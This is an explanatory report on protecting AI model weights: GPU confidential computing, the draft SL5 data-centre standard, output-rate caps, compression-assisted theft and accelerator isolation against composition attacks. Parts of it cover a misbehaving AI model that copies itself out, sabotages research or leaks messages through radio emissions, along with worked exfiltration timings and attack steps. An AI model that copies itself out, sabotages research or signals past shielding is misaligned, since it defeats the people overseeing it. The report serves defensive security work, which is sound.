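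On its own, confidential computing shuts out the administrators who run the host, but not necessarily those who run the job. Many companies use Kubernetes, a system that places and manages programs across large numbers of servers. Schambach and colleagues point out that its administrators can often open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its secrets despite the encryption. Their remedy is to release keys only to a particular program that has passed its own attestation, and to remove the operating system's tools for copying that program's memory. This added no measurable slowdown in their tests.

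### From one chip to a rack

The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so the links between GPUs need protection as well. Nvidia has extended its encryption outwards with each generation:

| Generation | Host to GPU | GPU to GPU | Largest protected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Unencrypted | One GPU, or eight with exposed links |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted | Eight GPUs |
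| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | Encrypted | Encrypted | A rack of 72 GPUs and 36 host processors |

Nvidia acknowledges that Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves the NVLink connections unencrypted for the sake of speed. Attestation in this mode covers both the GPUs and the switches between them, so a customer can check that the switches are configured correctly, but someone could still tap the links. Blackwell has dedicated circuits that encrypt this traffic at close to full speed, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum.

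Customers had to wait for the Blackwell feature. Nertney and Mandakolathur described encrypted groups of eight Blackwell GPUs in August 2025, but that month's release notes from Nvidia (2025) listed support for only one Blackwell GPU at a time. A user in the forum thread reported that NVLink did not appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs, and later confirmed that a newer driver had fixed this. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for its Kubernetes software now list the B200 in single- and multi-GPU configurations. Inline encryption of the PCIe connection, which would make bounce buffers unnecessary, has taken longer. Gu and colleagues note that the first support for it reached Linux only in February 2026, with more to come.

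Confidential computing also depends on the host processor. According to a comparison by Nvidia, its own Grace processor, which it pairs with Blackwell GPUs in 72-GPU racks, does not support it. A customer who wanted the full sequence on Blackwell therefore needed a server with an Intel or AMD processor, which seems to have ruled out Nvidia's most powerful Blackwell racks. Grace's successor, Vera, does support confidential computing. Nvidia says that a Vera Rubin rack encrypts the links between processors and GPUs, between GPUs, and to other devices, and that all of them form one protected area.

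Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that these racks are now in production. If they work as described, a technician who taps a cable or connector anywhere in the rack should get only ciphertext. Given what happened with Blackwell, though, a buyer should check the release notes before relying on this encryption.

Nvidia's competitors are harder to compare. AMD makes one of the two kinds of processor that can host a confidential Nvidia GPU, and also sells its own accelerators. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia builds confidential computing into every component of its rack, while AMD gives priority in its Helios rack to open standards for connecting components. This comparison describes the companies' priorities but doesn't show which of Helios's links AMD can encrypt.

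Google uses its TPUs in a private AI service that it announced in November 2025. Amazon's Trainium chips run in servers built on its Nitro System, which is designed to prevent Amazon's own operators from reaching customers' data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that such promises are usually hard for outsiders to verify, but that a third party has reviewed this one. In 2024 Amazon announced plans for an encrypted path from a customer's protected program into its Trainium2 chips.

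Google designs TPUs and Amazon designs Trainium chips, and each company also runs most of the data centres that house its chips. A customer who rents an Nvidia GPU from a separate cloud company can hope that the chipmaker and the cloud company won't both act against it. When a TPU or Trainium chip is in its designer's own data centre, the same company usually provides both the encryption and the physical security. That may improve coordination, but it gives the customer one fewer independent check.

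### What it costs in speed

Encryption takes time, and some companies have avoided confidential computing for that reason. Recent measurements of the slowdown vary widely. The lowest come from Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026), which reports tests of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, on an HGX B300 server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs. The tests used 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, with prompts of about 1,000 or 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Confidential mode lowered throughput (tokens produced per second) by 1.0% to 7.5%.

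Nvidia advertises this as "up to 98%" of normal performance. Only two of its fourteen results were that good, and the average loss was nearly 4%. The company also says it recorded how long users waited for the first token, but its results table omits those times. Still, a loss of a few per cent is small for a company that fears losing a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Schambach and colleagues got much worse results with a smaller model and an older chip. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on a single H200, with prompts and answers of 128 tokens each and 1 to 64 requests in a batch. They report a throughput overhead of 62.8% with the smallest batches, falling to 35.0% with larger ones. The time between tokens grew by a similar amount, 35.2% to 73.9%, so the overhead probably means that the unprotected machine was up to 62.8% faster, not that the protected one lost 62.8% of its speed. On that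 reading, the protected machine would have produced about 61% to 74% as many tokens as the unprotected one.

Much of the difference probably comes from how much work the GPU does per call from the host. Encryption and copying add some time to every call. If they added 1 millisecond, a 2-millisecond task would take 50% longer, but a 50-millisecond task only 2% longer. A small model with short prompts gives the GPU many small tasks. Nvidia also changed the software to hide some of the delay, for instance by copying finished tokens back to the host while the GPU continues to compute.

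Nvidia's tests with shorter prompts don't fit this explanation. The loss grew from 2.0% with 4 simultaneous requests to 7.5% with 128, although more requests should have given the GPU more work per call. A company considering confidential computing should therefore measure the loss on its own model. Both sets of tests covered only trained models answering requests, and training involves far more traffic between GPUs. Nvidia calls Vera Rubin's encrypted performance "near-native" but gives no comparable figures.

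### Who has called for it and who uses it

OpenAI gave this view one of its best-known statements in May 2024, in *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. It called for six measures:

1. Trusted computing for AI accelerators, so that weights stay encrypted until they reach an approved GPU.
2. Stronger isolation of networks and of customers who share a data centre.
3. New operational and physical security for data centres.
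4. Audit and compliance programmes designed for AI.
5. Use of AI in cyber defence.
6. Resilience, redundancy and further research.

OpenAI was asking the industry for these measures, not describing ones it already had. The first and third together closely match the division between chips and buildings. Under the third, OpenAI mentioned two-person rules, tamper-evident equipment and remote "kill switches" that could isolate a data centre or wipe its data during a suspected intrusion. Chipmakers have since begun selling much of what the first measure called for.

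The most prominent users so far have mostly wanted to protect their customers' data. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for a phone. Meta followed in 2025 with Private Processing for WhatsApp, and Google with Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on TPUs. In each service, the user's device checks the server before sending anything, and the company says its staff cannot read the request. The methods are much the same as for protecting weights, although here the private data belongs to the user and the likely snoop works for the operator.

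Apple initially used servers with its own chips and did more to guard against physical access than the standard arrangement requires. It said it photographs a server's components at high resolution before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch, then inspects the server again when it arrives at the data centre. Nvidia now says its GPUs will help expand Apple's service. So an operator can add its own physical checks to confidential computing, though they don't come with the chip.

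Companies are also starting to use the technology to protect weights. Nvidia says Dell and SpaceXAI use it on Blackwell GPUs to protect models installed on customers' own premises, where the model's owner wants to keep out the building's owner, among others. Nvidia also offers AI labs a "bare-metal" version, in which the lab controls an entire rented machine, without sharing it through virtual machines, and verifies it without trusting the provider's software.

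A survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC found that 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production and another 57% were testing it, VentureBeat reports. The Consortium exists to promote the technology, and the survey covered all uses, so this doesn't contradict Jain and colleagues' view that most AI models still run without it. The survey also found that 84% of respondents had difficulty validating attestation, which is a serious weakness because a customer who doesn't check the reports properly could send the key to a machine that should have failed the check.

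### What the vendors exclude

Nvidia acknowledges in its documents that confidential computing does not guarantee availability, so it cannot stop *denial of service*. The platform operator can still cut the power, block the network or refuse to start the job. These actions do not expose the weights, since the GPU's session keys are lost when it resets. But a saboteur may need only access to a power cable to delay a rival's training run.

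The *Trust & Threat Model* also excludes side channels. Nertney and Mandakolathur discuss "side-channel attacks" and explain how the GPU resists them, but their main examples are the performance counters and two ways of getting into the machine, the management controller and the debugging port. Turning these off does not stop a sensor from recording the chip's power use or radio emissions. Schambach and colleagues also exclude side channels from their threat model, although their software includes some defences against them.

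Nvidia's documents differ somewhat on which physical attacks the system protects against. Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection against "basic physical attacks" and exclude "sophisticated" ones. Their examples of basic attacks are interposers on PCIe and on the host's memory, though the TEE.fail attack of 2025 has put the promise for memory in doubt. Gu and colleagues' example of a sophisticated attack is opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside. Attacks of intermediate difficulty fall between these examples, and a technician with a well-equipped sponsor could attempt them. The *Trust & Threat Model* avoids this ambiguity by listing "physical attack" among the things that the system does not protect against, without distinguishing basic attacks from sophisticated ones.

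This arrangement is reasonable for an ordinary business that fears hackers and curious administrators, but less satisfactory for the owners of the most valuable models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 include a TEE with protection against physical attack, which Nvidia excludes. The building is usually expected to provide that protection, but a remote customer cannot check the building the way it checks the chip. An attestation report can show that a genuine GPU started with the right firmware, but it would look the same if a technician had attached a probe to the board.

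## The view that the building, the staff and the network boundary come first

An attacker who uses a probe has to get it to the machine and then get the recorded data out of the building. The second view of hardware security concentrates on those two steps. On this view, a company should decide who may come near the machines, never leave those people alone with them, and limit what can be sent over the network or carried out of the building.

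A guard can keep a stranger out without knowing what attack the stranger planned, whereas a chip designer has to foresee each kind of physical attack. Guards and locks also work with accelerators that a company already owns, and they hinder saboteurs as well as thieves. Governments have protected secrets this way for decades, so detailed rules for walls, doors and background checks already exist.

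The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in draft in March 2026, adapts those rules to AI data centres. Much of it concerns rooms, people and network links, but it also calls for accelerators that can shut out their host, protection against tampering, and checks on suppliers.

### Who wrote the standard and whom it should stop

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. About 100 people contributed to its technical work, including security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service. They note that the people thanked don't necessarily endorse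 the whole text. Two other people they thank work for the security-testing firm Irregular.

They have in mind an attacker at RAND's OC5 level, a state's top-priority operation with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. They also count a misbehaving AI model as a kind of insider, because it might try to copy itself out of the building or sabotage research.

The goal is for AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch SL5 on within six months of deciding to. This first version therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as constructing buildings, ordering hardware and training staff. It is written as additions to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, so that organisations already using the catalogue can see what is new.

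The main intended user is a company whose models do much of its AI research. Such a company might gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could keep that model off the internet. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could serve a model at all at SL5. The draft allows use inside the company, on a network with no outside connections. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, which housed the project, predicts that without a change of course AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

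### Zones, doors and shielded racks

The draft divides a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. Staff may store or process protected information only in a Red Zone, and a machine in a Black Zone has no network path to that information. The company's protected network, called the SL5 Network, lies entirely inside Red Zones but can span several sites. It contains the *Weight Enclaves*, isolated sections that hold the most sensitive weights and the machines that use them directly.

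A researcher could therefore work in a Red Zone office in San Francisco and send questions to a model in a distant data centre without entering the building that holds its weights. Traffic between the sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers at each end of the link, so a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic. Machines inside an enclave run only code that the company has tested and signed, and nobody may write and run code there on the spot. Experimental code runs elsewhere on the SL5 Network.

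Red Zones follow part of ICD 705, the American intelligence agencies' directive for rooms that hold their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous shell, even where pipes and ducts pass through. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them. Sensors monitor the entrances and detect movement inside, and guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets. The rules ban wireless devices, microphones and video-conferencing equipment. They would prohibit a recorder like the one an engineer allegedly hid at OpenAI, but only if the executives talked inside a Red Zone.

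Every entrance and exit is a *vestibule*, a small space between two doors, where one door can't open until the other has closed. The person inside must prove their identity in more than one way, such as with a badge and a code, while sensors check that nobody has followed them in. A stolen badge is therefore not enough to get in, and an employee can't hold the door for a stranger.

The machines in a Weight Enclave that process the protected models also need shielded racks, to stop their radio emissions from serving as a side channel. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might vary these signals deliberately to send messages. They require the racks to weaken signals by 100 decibels (dB) at frequencies from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, a range that includes those used by Wi-Fi. Decibels measure a ratio of powers:

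attenuation in dB = 10 × log₁₀(power without the shield ÷ power with it)

Every 10 dB of attenuation cuts the power by another factor of ten, so with 100 dB, a machine that radiated one watt would leak one ten-billionth of a watt.

The 100 dB figure comes from NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994). Ordinary secure rooms don't reach it, according to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*. Under ICD 705, builders typically put metal foil between layers of plasterboard, whereas the NSA's specification requires shielding on all six sides, with special doors and filters. A shielded rack can make up for a weaker room, but it has to let power, cooling and data through, and it only works when shut. It could protect against an antenna in the next building but not against a technician who has opened it for a repair. It is not settled whether racks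 need the full 100 dB.

### Staff levels, escorts and split keys

Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the *custodians* who handle the weights. Everybody fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one that the American government uses for security clearances. The obligations grow with each level:

| Level | Main checks and obligations |
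|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring, periodic criminal checks, audits of computer accounts |
| SenL-3 | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also undergo an interview, with interviews of referees, and give notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Also accept intensive monitoring of work on protected systems, and restrictions after leaving the company |

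The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everybody else, including SenL-4 staff and a vendor's engineers, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the company logs what they do. A large cluster needs frequent repairs, so its operator must either give technicians SenL-5, the highest clearance, or pay SenL-5 staff to escort them. Although almost anyone would notice a visitor clipping wires to a board, few people could tell a genuine replacement board from one with an extra chip, so the escort also has to understand the work.

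The same principle applies to commands. For sensitive operations on the weights or their keys, the draft requires *dual authorisation*: two people must approve, and for operations on the weights at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. A company can enforce this with an approval system, in which software waits for a second person to agree, or by splitting a key. A simple way to split a key *K*, which is a string of bits, is to generate a random string *A* of the same length and compute

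*B* = *K* ⊕ *A*

where ⊕ means "flip each bit of *K* wherever *A* has a 1". One custodian gets *A* and the other gets *B*. Flipping the same bits again restores the key, so *A* ⊕ *B* = *K*. But either share alone looks like random noise, and its holder knows no more about *K* than a stranger does. An administrator might be able to switch off an approval system, but no administrator can reconstruct *K* from one share. The weak moment comes when the custodians combine their shares, because the whole key then exists inside some machine, which must itself be trustworthy.

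Two custodians who conspire defeat the arrangement. NIST's catalogue suggests rotating the duty so that a corrupt custodian can't choose a partner. Suppose a company has 20 custodians, two of them corrupt, and draws one pair at random each day. There are 190 possible pairs, so the corrupt two would be drawn together about once every 190 days. That delay might stop an opportunist, but the attacker in the SL5 threat model has years and can shorten the wait by recruiting a third custodian. A corrupt custodian may also get past an honest partner who is tired, easily deceived or afraid to challenge a colleague.

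The value of a two-person rule therefore depends on how hard custodians are to corrupt, which private companies have limited ways to assess. They can use only the records that the law lets them see, while a government can check intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, but one of their three main open questions is whether any private vetting can be enough for SL5. If it can't, a company might need classified contracts, information from the government, or new laws. *AI Security Priorities* likewise argues that one company can't handle state attackers alone.

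Using the US government's clearance process would bring other problems. Thiergart said in 2025 that clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that a very high proportion of its technical staff, some perhaps irreplaceable, are not US citizens. The draft leaves open how to screen such staff to an equivalent standard.

Monitoring raises legal difficulties too. NIST's catalogue cites "compelling evidence" that some insider crimes follow visible signs of trouble at work, such as disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues, but warns that using personnel records to look for them could raise serious privacy concerns. It is unclear how much monitoring is feasible in California, where privacy and background-check laws protect employees, and in Illinois, which restricts the collection of fingerprints and face scans. California's rules matter most because many AI companies have offices there.

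At least one AI company already uses a milder form of these controls. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* (May 2025) describes more than 100 security measures, including two-person approval for access to weights. The measures for ASL-3, a level in the company's own safety policy, mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes the policy of the time, which excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" from that level's scope, whereas the SL5 draft is meant to protect against them.

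### The cap on outgoing data

Anthropic's measures also included preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) credits the idea to Greenblatt (2024). The limits work because a model's weights are far larger than its answers, so a link just fast enough for the answers would take a very long time to transmit the weights.

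In the SL5 draft, hardware enforces the cap at the boundary of each Weight Enclave. Ordinary monitoring software has to recognise a theft before it can stop it, but a link that physically can't carry more than a certain number of bits per second slows the thief even if nobody notices the theft and the thief controls every computer inside. The cap applies only to outgoing data, so new code and training data can enter quickly.

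The authors have not yet chosen a figure, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose the weights fill 1 terabyte (TB), which is 8 trillion bits, and the cap is 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s), or a million bits. The minimum time to steal them is

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds

or about 93 days. The result changes in proportion to the cap and to the size of the file:

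| Cap | What the thief sends | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 1 TB | About 93 days |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1 TB | About 22 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 1 TB compressed tenfold | About 9 days |

These are minimum times because they assume that the thief uses the entire link. That would block all legitimate answers for three months, which somebody would surely notice. A thief who took only a tenth of the capacity would need about two and a half years. But each enclave has its own allowance, so a thief who controls ten enclaves holding the same model can take a tenth from each and finish in about three months.

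A 1 Mbit/s link is slow by modern standards but carries a lot of text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) allows about 17 bits per token, enough to give each token in a vocabulary of about 100,000 its own number. At that rate, the link carries roughly 59,000 tokens a second, or 5 billion a day. This is far more than a research team could read, though it might be too little for a large public service or for thousands of AI agents exchanging long messages.

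The company can lower the cap further if it sends less data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from answers before they leave, combining results, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. Rinberg and colleagues used a small language model to predict the text of conversations with AI models, which let them compress the conversations to about a tenth of their size without losing any text. With that method, a cap of 0.1 Mbit/s would carry the same 59,000 tokens a second and raise the minimum theft time to two and a half years. But the small model must produce exactly the same numerical results at both ends, which current AI software doesn't guarantee.

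The same researchers propose a much stricter arrangement, in which the strongest model sends out only "yes" or "no" in reply to questions from a weaker model outside. On easier benchmarks, ten such answers (ten bits) let the weaker model solve 23% to 72% of the problems that it had failed and a stronger model had solved. On harder benchmarks, it solved 7% to 38% of such problems. These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the strong model could see the correct solution when it replied, and on the easier benchmarks the weak model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions.

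### Compression and copying from answers

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, argue that thieves could compress weights far more than companies normally do, because a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training. The researchers estimate that compressing weights by a factor of 16 to 100 could cut the time needed to steal them over the network from months to days. In the illustration above, 93 days would become about six days at the lower factor and less than one day at the higher.

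Their evidence is better for the lower compression factor. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to just over one bit per weight, and after retraining it scored 1.6 percentage points lower on a test of general knowledge. A model with 7 billion weights, compressed to about 1.5 bits per weight, fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, though it received only a twentieth as much retraining. For factors of 100 and more, they mainly measured how closely a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals, and did not fully test whether the model still worked. Companies also often use weights already reduced to 8 or 4 bits each, which leaves a thief less room to compress them further.

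Still, a prudent company would set its cap on the assumption that a thief could compress the weights. To make stealing them take at least 93 days even after hundredfold compression, it would have to lower the cap from 1 Mbit/s to 10 kbit/s, which carries only about 590 tokens a second. That might be enough for a few researchers but not for a laboratory full of automated ones. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that must leave, and say that otherwise a company needs other controls.

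American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of *distillation*, which means copying a model through its answers. Distillation avoids the cap because the thief takes only what the link is meant to carry. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that somebody with access to a model might recreate it this way over time, although the model's refusals could make its dangerous abilities harder to copy. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models are usually significantly worse than the originals.

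Outsiders couldn't query a model on the SL5 Network, since the network has no outside connection. An employee could, so the draft treats outputs as protected. It would be harder to tell an employee who collects answers for a rival from one who collects them for work. A cap on volume helps even less with what RAND calls algorithmic insights, which are small enough to cross the slowest link in a moment.

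### A drive carried out of the door

Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude physical insiders, who could copy the weights onto a USB drive. The cap does not prevent this kind of theft. A fingernail-sized memory card can hold 1 TB, and someone who carries a full one through a doorway in one minute moves data at about 133 gigabits per second, more than 130,000 times the illustrative cap.

The draft even makes such journeys routine. When a company needs to move more data between enclaves than the cap allows, it must send the data on encrypted physical media, so couriers will sometimes carry entire models between buildings. Vestibules and escorts can make it harder to take a drive without permission, but they do less to stop an authorized courier from taking it somewhere else on the way.

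The company must therefore encrypt every stored copy and keep the key somewhere else. But a typical key is only 256 bits long, so it fits on a scrap of paper or passes through a 1 Mbit/s link in about a quarter of a millisecond. An insider could carry out the drive, and a hacker could send out the key. To prevent this, the company can split the key between custodians or keep it in a *hardware security module*, a sealed device that uses keys but never releases them.

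Encrypting stored copies doesn't protect the weights in a running machine. Suppose a state has recruited a technician to attach a recorder to a server. The technician has to get the recorder through the vestibule and install it in front of an escort. The cap and the shielding would make it hard to transmit the data from inside, so the technician also has to come back for the recorder later. The technician could be caught at any of these steps. But if the technician completes them all undetected, and the tapped connection is unencrypted, the state gets the weights.

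The company might at least be able to trace stolen copies. Brown and colleagues hid a mark in one layer of a model, and such a mark could record when and where the company made that copy. The mark survived ordinary retraining, but they didn't test it against deliberate removal. If each site had its own mark, the company could tell which building a stolen copy came from, but only if it could examine the copy, which a state could prevent by keeping it secret.

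### What it would cost to work this way

The draft makes it very difficult to train one model across several data centres, which some companies want to do. Each Weight Enclave must fit in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. But during training, the sites need to exchange *gradients*, the corrections they calculate for each weight. A full set of gradients has as many numbers as the model has weights, so a link too slow for stealing the weights is also too slow for sharing gradients in the usual way.

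A limit meant to protect the weights has to be far tighter than one meant only to discourage training across sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that making each exchange of gradients take ten hours might deter such training, but a company could hardly feel safe if a thief needed only ten hours to take the weights. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites might exchange gradients once a day by carrying drives between them, which would suit only some kinds of training. They would relax the rule if somebody could show that two or more encryption devices in series protect a long-distance link against a state, and they list this as another of their main open questions.

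Daily work would also slow down. Thiergart warned in 2025 that the strict separation of secrets common in government programmes would make AI companies uncompetitive, and that top engineers would refuse to move to data centres in the desert. Red Zone offices in cities address the relocation problem, but the people in them would still have to do without the open internet, wireless devices and informal experiments on the most sensitive models. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, an undated page from a research training programme, lists measuring researchers' productivity on an isolated network as work still to be done. The size of the slowdown is therefore unknown, although it may decide whether any company adopts the standard voluntarily.

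Under the draft, the company's chief security officer or site manager certifies that a Red Zone meets the rules. The draft expresses doubt that this gives as much assurance as government accreditation. A manager under pressure to open a new site on time has a reason to be lenient, and an outside customer would have little more than the manager's word to rely on.

A narrower design may avoid some of these costs. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 buildings that only run finished models, and says companies can build them today with proven technology. The buildings would use *data diodes* (devices that physically let data pass in only one direction), rarely changed software and tight limits on who may enter. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these restrictions make them unsuitable for most other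 uses. They would do little to protect a model that researchers are still changing.

Thiergart and colleagues expected to revise their draft substantially, but no second version appears to have come out by early December 2026. A web edition they updated in June is still version 0.1. In that edition, the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still lists vetting, the detection of malicious data and the security of links between enclaves as unresolved.

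Official interest has grown. The agenda for NIST's July workshop on AI data centres (NIST, 2026) shows that Thiergart presented the standard there. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that NIST has since released SP 800-239, its own draft analysis of the security of these data centres. The task force plans to build a prototype SL5 data centre with leading AI companies, and MATS is looking for people to physically test its components on site.

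## The view that the accelerator should trust nothing around it

A technician who gets a recorder past the guards and attaches it to a server can steal a model if the tapped connection carries unencrypted weights. Under the third view of hardware security, only the accelerator would ever hold the weights in readable form, so the recorder would capture only encrypted weights.

Commercial confidential computing only partly removes the accelerator's need to trust the host. In Nvidia's present design, the host's processor decrypts the weights before passing them to the GPU, so anyone who defeats that processor's protection gets the model without touching the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's single-TEE option avoids this because the host acts only as a "router" for data it cannot read. The company then has one chip to defend, but that chip must control who may read its memory and which programs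 it will run, as the host used to do. Preventing someone from opening the chip's package and probing it is a separate engineering problem, and until it is solved, the logic inside the chip cannot protect the weights from that attack.

### Taking access away from the host

A host normally reaches an accelerator's memory through *direct memory access* (DMA), which lets one device copy data to or from another's memory without a processor handling each piece. Under *device-controlled isolation*, the accelerator keeps the table of which regions the host may reach, and the host cannot edit it. A job then runs in this order:

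1. The host copies the encrypted weights and prompt into the accelerator's memory.
2. The accelerator revokes the host's access to those regions.
3. Once it has confirmed that the access is gone, it decrypts the weights and prompt.
4. It computes the answer.
5. It encrypts the answer.
6. It restores the host's access to the encrypted answer, but not to the weights.

The host must lose access before decryption begins, because a hostile host could use even a millisecond of overlap to copy readable weights. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires this order for accelerators in a Weight Enclave. It also requires key storage inside the accelerator that the host can't reach, and encryption on the links between accelerators.

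*ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built on a Huawei Ascend 910A, a data-centre accelerator of the kind Huawei calls an NPU (neural processing unit). Most of the team worked at Huawei's Zurich laboratory, so they could change the chip's firmware, and they needed no new hardware. Their design trusts only the NPU. The model's owner and the customer each agree on a secret key with the NPU through the untrusted host, and the NPU's built-in identity and firmware measurements let both check that the chip is genuine.

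The weights stay locked and decrypted for the whole session. For each new prompt, the NPU locks and unlocks only the small regions that hold the prompt and the answer, and it overwrites the old prompt with zeros before the host regains access. A hostile host could try to interrupt the chip while it is locking its memory, so decryption can't start until the part that manages memory reports that the lock succeeded. The firmware also blocks debugging commands that would let the host inspect memory.

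The SL5 draft cites Ascend-CC as its example of this approach, but Dhar and colleagues name two earlier systems that also treated the host as completely untrusted. One, ShEF, was designed for reprogrammable chips. The other, for accelerators made by the British company Graphcore, needed substantial hardware changes and a special compiler. Ascend-CC works with PyTorch, software many AI developers already use.

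Designs that depend on the host's TEE put the decisive controls outside the accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation and code checks on Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a TEE in the host processor. *FlexServe* (2026), a system for running language models on phones, relies on a small monitor on the phone's main processor to switch the NPU between an open and a protected mode. The monitor can hide the NPU from the operating system, but a flaw in the monitor could expose the model. This is a sensible compromise on a phone, where the processor and NPU usually share one chip, but in a server a technician can reach the connection between the processor and the accelerator.

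With Ascend-CC, a technician who taps the connection between the host and the accelerator, or reads the host's memory modules, gets ciphertext. Replacing the host with a tampered one gains the technician nothing either. The technician can still pull the plug (denial of service) or measure the accelerator's power use and radio emissions (side channels), and Dhar and colleagues leave both kinds of attack out of scope. Ganji (2025), in *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, warned that an attacker who monitors a chip's emissions might extract weights even when the chip computes on encrypted data, and that aiming a laser at the circuits could also make the chip leak information. Ganji thinks the right cryptographic methods can stop some of these attacks, but with considerable overhead.

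### Permitted operations in a harmful order

A model runs as a long series of small programs, most of which multiply tables of numbers called matrices. Even when the accelerator's memory is locked, the host normally chooses the programs, their order and the data for each one. In a *composition attack*, a hostile host chains permitted operations together so that they leak information.

Suppose an accelerator permits just two operations. One multiplies a block of weights by a block of input, and the other encrypts a result and sends it to the customer. An honest job multiplies its way through dozens of layers and sends only the final answer. The attacker supplies the identity matrix *I* as input and asks for the result after a single multiplication. Multiplying by *I* leaves a matrix unchanged, just as multiplying a number by 1 does, so

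*W* × *I* = *W*

and the "answer" is the block of weights *W*. The attacker repeats this for every block. The results leave the chip encrypted with the customer's key, but somebody who controls the host can also sign up as a customer.

Signed code doesn't prevent this. Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators in a Weight Enclave to check a signature on their firmware and on every program they run. That keeps out programs written by an attacker, but both programs in the example are genuine. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes sabotage that exploits the same weakness. A robot carries several approved models, and an attacker swaps the one that detects obstacles for another that usually reports none. A check at loading time doesn't detect the swap, because neither model has been altered.

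A signed program can also contain a mistake. Lindenmeier and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, cite a demonstration in which oversized input overwrote part of a GPU program's memory and made the program run instructions the attacker chose. They add that, unlike ordinary processors, Nvidia GPUs don't mark memory as off limits for running code. WarpGuard records which programs run and compares them with what the application should have launched. Because it trusts the operating system and the driver, it helps against a hijacked application but not against a hostile host.

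Signing also gives attackers more reason to recruit the people who prepare the code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a build process that always gives identical results, so that several parties can compile the same source code and compare the output. Otherwise a corrupt engineer could show everyone harmless source code and sign something else.

The SL5 draft mentions two possible answers to composition attacks. Ascend-CC uses the first, which is to approve the whole sequence of programs in advance. Let *K*ₘ be the key that the model's owner shares with the NPU, and *K*ₐ the customer's key. A tag is a short check value that only someone with the right key can compute. For a job with three programs, *B*₁ to *B*₃, the check works like this:

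1. The owner encrypts the weights and programs and computes a tag over the programs in their proper order, *S* = Tag(*K*ₘ; *B*₁, *B*₂, *B*₃).
2. The host loads the encrypted files, places the programs at, say, addresses 10, 20 and 30, and puts three tasks in a queue that point to those addresses.
3. The host sends the addresses to the customer, who already has *S* and returns two tags, *P*₁ = Tag(*K*ₐ; 10, 20, 30) and *P*₂ = Tag(*K*ₐ; *S*).
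4. When the host gives the order to start, the NPU first cuts off its access to both the memory and the queue.
5. The NPU reads the addresses in the queue and recomputes *P*₁. If the host has queued 10, 30, 20, the tags differ and the job stops.
6. The NPU decrypts the programs at those addresses and recomputes *S* and *P*₂. This catches a host that kept the right addresses but put a different program at one of them.
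7. Only then does it decrypt the weights.

The host has neither key, so it can't approve a sequence of its own. But each task in the queue also specifies where its program will find its data, and the published protocol includes no tag covering those locations. A separate rule stops the host from copying out anything it copied in, including the weights. That rule may not stop every attack that keeps the programs in order but feeds them the wrong data.

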